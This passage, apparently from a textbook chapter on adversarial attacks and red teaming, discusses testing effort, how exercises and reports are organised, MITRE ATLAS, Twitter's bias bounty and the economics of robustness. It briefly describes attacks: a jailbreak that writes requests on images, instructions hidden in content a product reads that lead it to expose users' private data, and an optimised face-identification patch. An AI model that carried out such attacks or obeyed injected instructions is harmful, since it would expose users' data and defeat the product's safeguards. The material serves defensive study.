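One success shows that an attack is possible, but a system that survives many attacks may still fail against an untried one. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason. They give the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure, but an attacker can search for the inputs most likely to cause one.

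An attempt can also fail because the tester has the wrong idea, gives up too soon or uses a poor method, as in the FraudBench runs that produced mostly invalid records.

A tester can easily give up too soon. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 paid workers tried to get language models to violate the order of priority among their instructions. The workers could revise their attacks after each attempt and earn a bounty for succeeding. Against GPT-5-Mini, only 1.5 percent of attempts succeeded, but the workers made about 33 attempts on each of 271 tasks and succeeded on 36 percent of the tasks.

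If every attempt had an independent 1.5 percent chance of success, ten attempts would all fail with probability 0.985¹⁰, or 86 percent. For 33 attempts, the probability would still be 61 percent. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent and some tasks are harder than others. A tester who keeps rewording one idea would probably learn even less from her failures.

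An honest report of failure describes the search, as in "Two people with no inside knowledge tried 60 sentences based on five ideas over nine hours, and none worked." That result is useful, but those 60 failures aren't enough to show that the model resists manual attacks.

### A model report

The tester's finished report on the pothole model might look like this. The full texts and scores, including the failures, would go in an attached file.

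| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Adding one sentence that mentions a school often raises a minor pothole report above the threshold for next-day inspection. |
| Target | Council's pothole model, version 3.2, through the public web form, 14 to 17 September 2026. |
| Threat model | The attacker wants a score of 60 or more for a hole that isn't urgent. She sees only the score, may add one sentence that says nothing about the hole, and may make 300 queries. |
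| Settings and preprocessing | The form has no adjustable settings. It removes line breaks and cuts reports off after 1,000 characters. All the test reports were shorter than that. |
| Search | 30 sentences tried on one report. One succeeded and 29 failed. The successful sentence then worked on four of five other reports. Of nine rewordings, the six that kept the word "school" worked and the three without it didn't. |
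| Confirmation set | 48 new reports, each about a different hole that an inspector had visited and rated as not urgent. |
| True label | Six inspectors who didn't know the purpose rated the reports, three for each version. The majority rated all 48 clean versions and 46 of the 48 altered ones as not urgent. |
| Clean versions | The model scored 40 of the 48 correctly, below 60. The other eight don't count. |
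| Harmless change | With "rugby" in place of "school", 1 of the 40 reached 60. |
| Result | With "school", 29 of the 40 reached 60. Inspectors rated two of these as urgent, which leaves 27 successes in 40, or 67.5 percent. This supports a true rate above about 53 percent for reports of this kind (one-sided 95 percent confidence). |
| Checks | The tester repeated the result the next day. An analyst at another council reproduced it with her texts. Nobody has replicated it. |
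| Transfer | It worked on version 3.1. There was no evidence of transfer to a neighbouring council's model or to a language model. The county refused access to its model. |
| Cost | 298 queries to the target and 390 to other models. The tester worked for 11 hours and the inspectors for 5 in total. |
| Not tested | Whether the council would actually inspect the hole the next day. A clerk checks the list each morning and can remove reports. |

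## Red teams, disclosure and public records of attacks

The pothole tester couldn't find out whether the council would send an inspector the next day without letting a false alarm run through a working public service, which she had no authority to do. A system's owner gives a red team that authority so that its members can attack the system and find its weaknesses.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) reviewed recent exercises and research and found that the meaning and structure of AI red teaming remain unsettled. They warn that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". Readers can therefore judge an exercise only if the team explains what it was allowed to do, what it tried and what happened.

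### How an exercise runs

Suppose a ferry company charges 40 for a car and 90 for a van. At check-in, a camera photographs each vehicle and a classifier labels it a car or a van. The company hires a red team to find out whether a van driver could get the car fare.

The red team's work starts with a signed agreement. The ferry company can let the team use a check-in lane, but if another firm runs the classifier on its own servers, that firm has to agree too. The agreement limits the test to one lane on days without sailings, and puts the payment system and customers' photographs off limits. It also names a person who can stop the test at any time.

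Next, the team decides what would count as success. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of Microsoft's AI red team, recommends starting from the possible harm and working back to the attacks that could cause it. The harm here is a lost fare, so the team succeeds when a van driver pays 40, not when the classifier becomes less sure. For each finding, Microsoft's team describes the system, the person the team is imitating, the methods, the weakness and the impact. That person may be someone who means no harm, such as a camper-van owner who gets the wrong fare by accident.

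The company also has to decide how much to tell the team. A driver sees only the fare, so a team that sees only the fare can show what a driver could achieve. A team with the classifier's scores and training photographs will find more weaknesses in the same time, but its success is weaker evidence of what drivers could do. The company could withhold this information for the first few days and then provide it.

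A red team needs people with different knowledge. Someone who has worked in the check-in lanes may know that vans with side windows often pass for cars, which suggests sticking dark panels on a van to imitate windows. A machine-learning specialist would add controls by sending the same van through without panels and then with white panels of the same size. Someone who knows the fare rules has to decide whether a converted van still counts as a van. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model could judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contained hate speech, but they needed human experts to judge replies about medicine or cybersecurity.

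The team sets its stopping rules in advance. It might stop after 200 passes through the lane, or once an attack has worked on three kinds of van and passed the controls. It would stop at once if a real customer paid the wrong fare. Without a minimum amount of testing, a team could give up after an hour and report that it had found nothing.

When it finishes, the team hands over its photographs, the fares and a record of its failed attempts. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams make the repairs. The ferry company might retrain the classifier on disguised vans or install a laser to measure each vehicle's height. The red team then tries the old panels again, along with new disguises meant to beat the repair, and sends ordinary vehicles through to check that the repair hasn't caused new mistakes. Bullwinkel and colleagues call repeated rounds of attack and repair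 "break-fix cycles", and warn that a repair can create new risks.

### MITRE's attack on a face-identification service

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks, includes an exercise in which MITRE's red team attacked a commercial face-identification service. The service compares a picture of a face with a list of people and returns an identity. The team wanted a targeted misclassification, in which the service returns a wrong identity chosen by the attacker.

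*Case Studies Page*, a copy of an early edition of the catalogue, describes the team's attack. The team first gathered information about the model and used a valid account to find out which identities the service could return. It then trained a surrogate model on open data and used the surrogate to design a patch, a visible pattern to place in front of the camera. Finally, it submitted images containing the patch through the service's programming interface and got the misclassification it wanted.

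A program designed the patch, so this was an optimised attack. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, a copy of the later ATLAS record, names the method as expectation over transformation. The program simulates many views of the patch, with different angles, distances and light, and looks for the patch with the highest average:

average = [P(target | view 1) + P(target | view 2) + … + P(target | view n)] / n

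P(target | view 1) is the probability the surrogate assigns to the target identity in the first view. Suppose one patch scores 0.9 from straight ahead and 0.1 from each of four other angles, for an average of 0.26, while another scores 0.5 from all five angles. The program chooses the second patch because its average is higher. It uses the average because the wearer can't control the camera angle. The researchers who designed stickers for road signs had to solve the same problem.

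ATLAS lists the patch as a physical countermeasure, a category that also includes disguises, decoys and laser pointers, according to MITRE D3FEND's *Physical Countermeasures*. A hand-made version of the patch would belong in the same category.

MITRE's record describes the attack but doesn't name the service, give the terms of the authorisation, the number of attempts or the success rate, or mention any repair and retest. The early edition gives the source as "None". Readers can learn that such an attack is possible and how the team organised it, but they must rely on MITRE's account of the result and can't tell whether the patch worked once or every time.

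In Microsoft's exercise on an internal service of Azure, its cloud platform, the team used a valid account to enter the network, found the model file and training data, and copied both, according to PromptRiskDB. It could then calculate its attack with full knowledge of the model, check it on the live service, and replay it. Better access controls, an ordinary security measure, would have kept the team from getting the model file. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) likewise concluded from an exercise at Microsoft that access control and permissions remained the most important protection for systems that use machine learning.

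### What Microsoft found about simple attacks

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that basic techniques "often work just as well as, and sometimes better than" gradient-based attacks. One reason they give is that gradient-based attacks take a lot of computation and usually need full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't provide. The other is that the model is only one part of a product, and the most effective attacks often combine weaknesses in several parts.

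In one operation, the team tested a model that takes a picture and a written request. The model usually refused to help with illegal activities when the team typed the request, but often complied when they put the same request on the picture. Like the apple labelled "iPod", this attack needed only legible writing, but it affected the model's behaviour rather than its recognition of an object.

Another operation chained several hand-written attacks. The team first used prompts in a language with little training data to discover which internal functions a product could run. It then hid instructions in material the product would read, which made the product write a program that called those functions. Running the program exposed users' private data, which was more harmful than any single wrong answer from the model would have been.

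Knowing what a model can do helps testers choose their attacks. Testing a small model with encoded instructions wastes time if the model can't decode them. The team also found that the larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 family were generally better at following instructions, which may make them easier to manipulate. Zheng and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for why their hand-written text fooled GPT-4 but not the Llama graders.

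Bullwinkel and colleagues' findings are good evidence that hand-made attacks work on real products, including those of a company with a large security staff. They are weaker evidence that hand-made attacks work better than optimised ones, because the paper gives no success rates for either kind and a team that tries simple attacks first will find more weaknesses with them. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that Apruzzese and colleagues' 100 phishing pages evaded the detector, but the pages only made it uncertain.

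Microsoft's team automates some of its work because it has too many products to test entirely by hand. Its software, PyRIT, can generate variations of a prompt, run attacks and score the replies. Repeating a prompt is useful because the same prompt can produce different results. In a test for gender bias, the team gave an image generator each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

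### Twitter's bounty for harms in its image cropping

A company can also invite outsiders to look for faults. Twitter used a model to decide which part of a photograph to show in users' timelines. The model had learned from eye-tracking data to predict where people would look first. In October 2020, users complained that the model treated some groups of people unfairly, and Twitter's own tests confirmed this. In May 2021, the company began showing most photographs uncropped.

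In 2021, Twitter offered prizes for finding further harms in its image-cropping system. It gave entrants the model and the cropping code, and accepted submissions from 30 July to 6 August (Twitter, 2021). The hardest part was deciding how to score the submissions. Security bounties have established ways to rate a flaw, but Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) reports that the organisers found very little research that separated algorithmic harms into types and scored each one.

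The rubric for Twitter's algorithmic bias bounty took account of the type of harm, how badly it affected people and how many people it affected. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* explains that points varied by type of harm, and that the company concentrated on types researchers had neglected, such as how a system represents a group. Entrants also earned credit for explaining why their approach mattered. Four judges from AI and information security graded the entries.

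| Prize | Amount | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First | $3,500 | The model preferred slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned faces |
| Second | $1,000 | It rarely chose people with white hair as the most noticeable in a group |
| Third | $500 | It favoured English over Arabic script in memes |
| Most innovative | $1,000 | It preferred emojis with lighter skin |
| Most generalizable | $1,000 | Adding a simple border to a picture prevented the crop |

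Only the border is clearly an attack that a person could carry out by hand. The other findings concern errors that ordinary users could run into without trying to fool anything. *Twitter image cropping algorithm bias competition bounty def con*, a repost of an article from The Verge, reports that the rules covered both harm that arises from well-meant posts and harm that someone causes with a specially designed image.

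The points measured how much a finding mattered, not how well the evidence supported it. In *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report*, a researcher ran the model on photographs labelled by household income and found that it favoured cheap rooms but expensive objects. Anyone with the same pictures can check that result. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether it amounts to stereotyping or damages someone's reputation, as the researcher argued.

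The bounty's main strength was that outsiders could repeat the tests. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* describes the model as thoroughly documented and very easy to run. But Twitter was already phasing out the cropping, so it risked less by publishing the model than a bank would by publishing its fraud detector.

### What the public records verify

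A team can submit its findings to public records, which differ in what is checked before an entry appears.

ATLAS describes how attacks unfold, so that defenders can recognise the steps. MITRE (2024) bases its case studies on real attacks or realistic red-team exercises. Contributors to the early edition were asked for attacks on commercial systems in use, but not for a success rate or a control. Four of its 11 cases, including the face-identification exercise, give no source. According to the MITRE ATLAS data documentation, the ATLAS website compares each uploaded case study with a template. This check can detect missing fields but not false claims.

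Some contributors also have a commercial interest. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* reports that iProov, which sells identity checks, announced that ATLAS had accepted a scenario from iProov's red team in which the attacker replaces the live camera feed with other video. Its inclusion suggests that MITRE considers the scenario realistic, but not that anyone outside iProov has repeated it.

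The Cylance record describes text added to malicious files as a "universal bypass" of the company's malware detector. Cylance disputed that the bypass was universal.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new case studies, monthly updates and a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. The filter helps readers avoid the common mistake of assuming that criminals have used every technique in the catalogue. PromptRiskDB lists the maturity of physical countermeasures as "demonstrated" and labels the face-identification case an exercise.

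MITRE also runs a private exchange for incidents. Anyone can submit an incident, and MITRE passes anonymised data to a group of trusted contributors. Companies may report more if nobody can identify them, but anonymity makes it harder for outsiders to check what happened.

CVE entries identify flaws in particular products, such as Proofpoint's exposed scores, and can remain in the catalogue even if the company denies the flaw. NVD's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023) concerns the algorithm that ranked posts on Twitter. The algorithm treated unfollows, mutes, blocks and reports as signs of poor quality, so people could coordinate these actions against an account. According to the entry, people did this in March and April 2023. Twitter replied that it had deliberately designed the algorithm to respond to such actions.

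This was a hand-made attack on a scoring model, and like Proofpoint's leak, it fits the catalogue's categories badly. The complaint was that people could distort a ranking, but NIST's analysis records no loss of integrity and a high loss of availability, the category for services that stop working. Both sides could dispute whether the algorithm's behaviour was a vulnerability even if they agreed on what it did.

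The AI Incident Database covers other AI harms as well as attacks, and it relies mostly on press reports. Its editors check that a report describes a harm or near-harm involving an AI system, but they don't rerun any attack it describes.

| Record | What someone checks | Could a stranger repeat the finding? |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS case study | Software checks the format, and MITRE decides what to publish | Only if the case links to enough detail, which the face-identification case doesn't |
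| CVE entry | That the report concerns a specific flaw in a specific product | Only if the linked material describes the test |
| AI Incident Database | That the reports describe a relevant incident | Rarely, because press reports seldom include the inputs and settings |
| Twitter bounty entry | Judges grade the code, the argument and the harm | Usually, because Twitter released the model |

An attack can appear in any of these records even if no independent team has replicated it. An entry is a useful starting point for testing a claim, but the number of entries doesn't show how common or reliable an attack is.

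### Definitions, standards and legal duties

NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, defines terms such as evasion and poisoning and describes known defences. Companies don't have to follow it, but shared definitions make their reports easier to compare.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series of international standards describes how to assess the robustness of neural networks. One part covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that a model's output stays within set limits for every input in a defined range. Such a proof might cover every version of a picture in which no pixel changes by more than 2 percent. It wouldn't cover an apple with a note stuck to it, because the note changes some pixels by much more than that. The standards are voluntary unless a contract or law makes them binding.

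Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also explicitly requires measures, where appropriate, against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. It sets no maximum attack success rate and doesn't prescribe a particular test, so providers must still decide which attacks are realistic and how much testing is enough.

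The Act's high-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and evaluating what students have learned, so many credit-scoring and essay-marking systems will have to comply. The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 for these uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws. The EU postponed both dates in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

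### Legal protection for researchers

A tester who means well can still break the law or a website's terms of use. In 2022, the US Department of Justice adopted a policy that federal prosecutors should not bring charges under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. A company can still sue the researcher or close their account, and the policy does not apply in other countries.

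It is also unclear how far a policy on security research covers someone who shows that an essay scorer gives nonsense high marks. Companies differ on whether they treat such findings as security research. Twitter kept its cropping contest separate from its security bounty and said it would close any bias report sent to the security programme as "Not Applicable".

Written permission is safer than relying on good intentions. Entrants in Twitter's contest had permission to examine the model if they followed the contest's rules on conduct and disclosure. They could also run the released code on their own computers, without experimenting on other people's accounts.

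Permission to test doesn't automatically include permission to publish. According to the early ATLAS page, contributors should make sure they are allowed to share the information and should practise responsible disclosure, which means telling the company first and giving it time to respond. McAfee, for example, told Tesla and Mobileye about the tape more than four months before publishing.

### Does the model itself have to be robust?

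Red teams find more weaknesses than companies can fix, so companies have to decide which ones matter. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* argues that most applications have no immediate need for an adversarially robust model, one that attackers can't easily fool. Training such a model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as standard training, and it is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

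The paper compares the two kinds of model with a simple calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust one gets attacks wrong only as often as other inputs. If an ordinary error costs 1 and a successful attack costs k, the average costs per input are:

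ordinary model = (1 − p)(1 − A) + kp

robust model = (1 − p + kp)(1 − A + z)

If both kinds of error cost the same, k is 1 and the costs are equal when z = pA. With an accuracy of 95 percent and attacks making up 1 percent of inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points. A robust model would have to be at least 94.05 percent accurate to be worth using, before counting the cost of training it.

The result depends heavily on k. Setting the two costs equal for any value of k gives:

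z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, z rises to 8.7 points, and a robust model with only 86.3 percent accuracy would break even. According to the paper, the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. A borrower who gets a loan by mistake may repay it, but a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad.

The paper's stronger argument is that other parts of a system can often remove the risk more cheaply. A company can require customers to identify themselves, add rules that are hard to evade, or retrain its model often enough that attacks go out of date. It can also have people check a random sample of predictions to estimate an upper limit for p. If they check 300 and find no attacks, the true share is probably below 1 percent, provided they would recognise an attack.

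In one of the paper's cases, attackers defrauded a Chinese government tax system that used face recognition. They animated stolen photographs to pass the identity check and obtained $77 million. The paper suggests registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key for signing invoices. A more robust face model might have stopped some of the fake videos, but with a key, the system would not have to rely on a face alone.

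The paper itself provides part of a good reply to this argument. It rates evasion by attackers who see only a model's outputs as "Realistic", and says that a robust model would be an important defence in such cases and that banks and governments are at special risk. It also predicts that attackers will turn to the model once companies have closed the easier routes, so a company that successfully follows its advice may need a robust model later.

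The paper also leaves out many of the attacks most relevant here. It examines eight cases, mostly from ATLAS, after excluding cases in which people worked without software. This makes sense for a paper about automated attacks, but it removes the attacks that take the least effort. Winder, Jubinski and colleagues (2021), in *Odyssey*, give an example from Tumblr, which began using machine learning to flag adult content in December 2018. Some users got around it by adding innocent, unrelated material to their posts. Such attacks need neither a stolen model nor specialist skills, so p may be higher than the eight cases suggest.

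Robust training may not solve this problem either, because it works best against the kind of change used in training, as with Niewzwaag and colleagues' credit models. A model trained to resist small calculated changes could still accept an invented salary.

The choice therefore depends partly on whether the system can check the fact the attacker is trying to hide. The ferry company can measure a van's height, and a lender can ask for a payslip. An essay scorer has no such outside check, because the quality it judges is in the text the candidate controls. Its operator can have a person read every essay, as ETS does for the GRE, but the software's resistance to manipulation matters much more if it marks alone.
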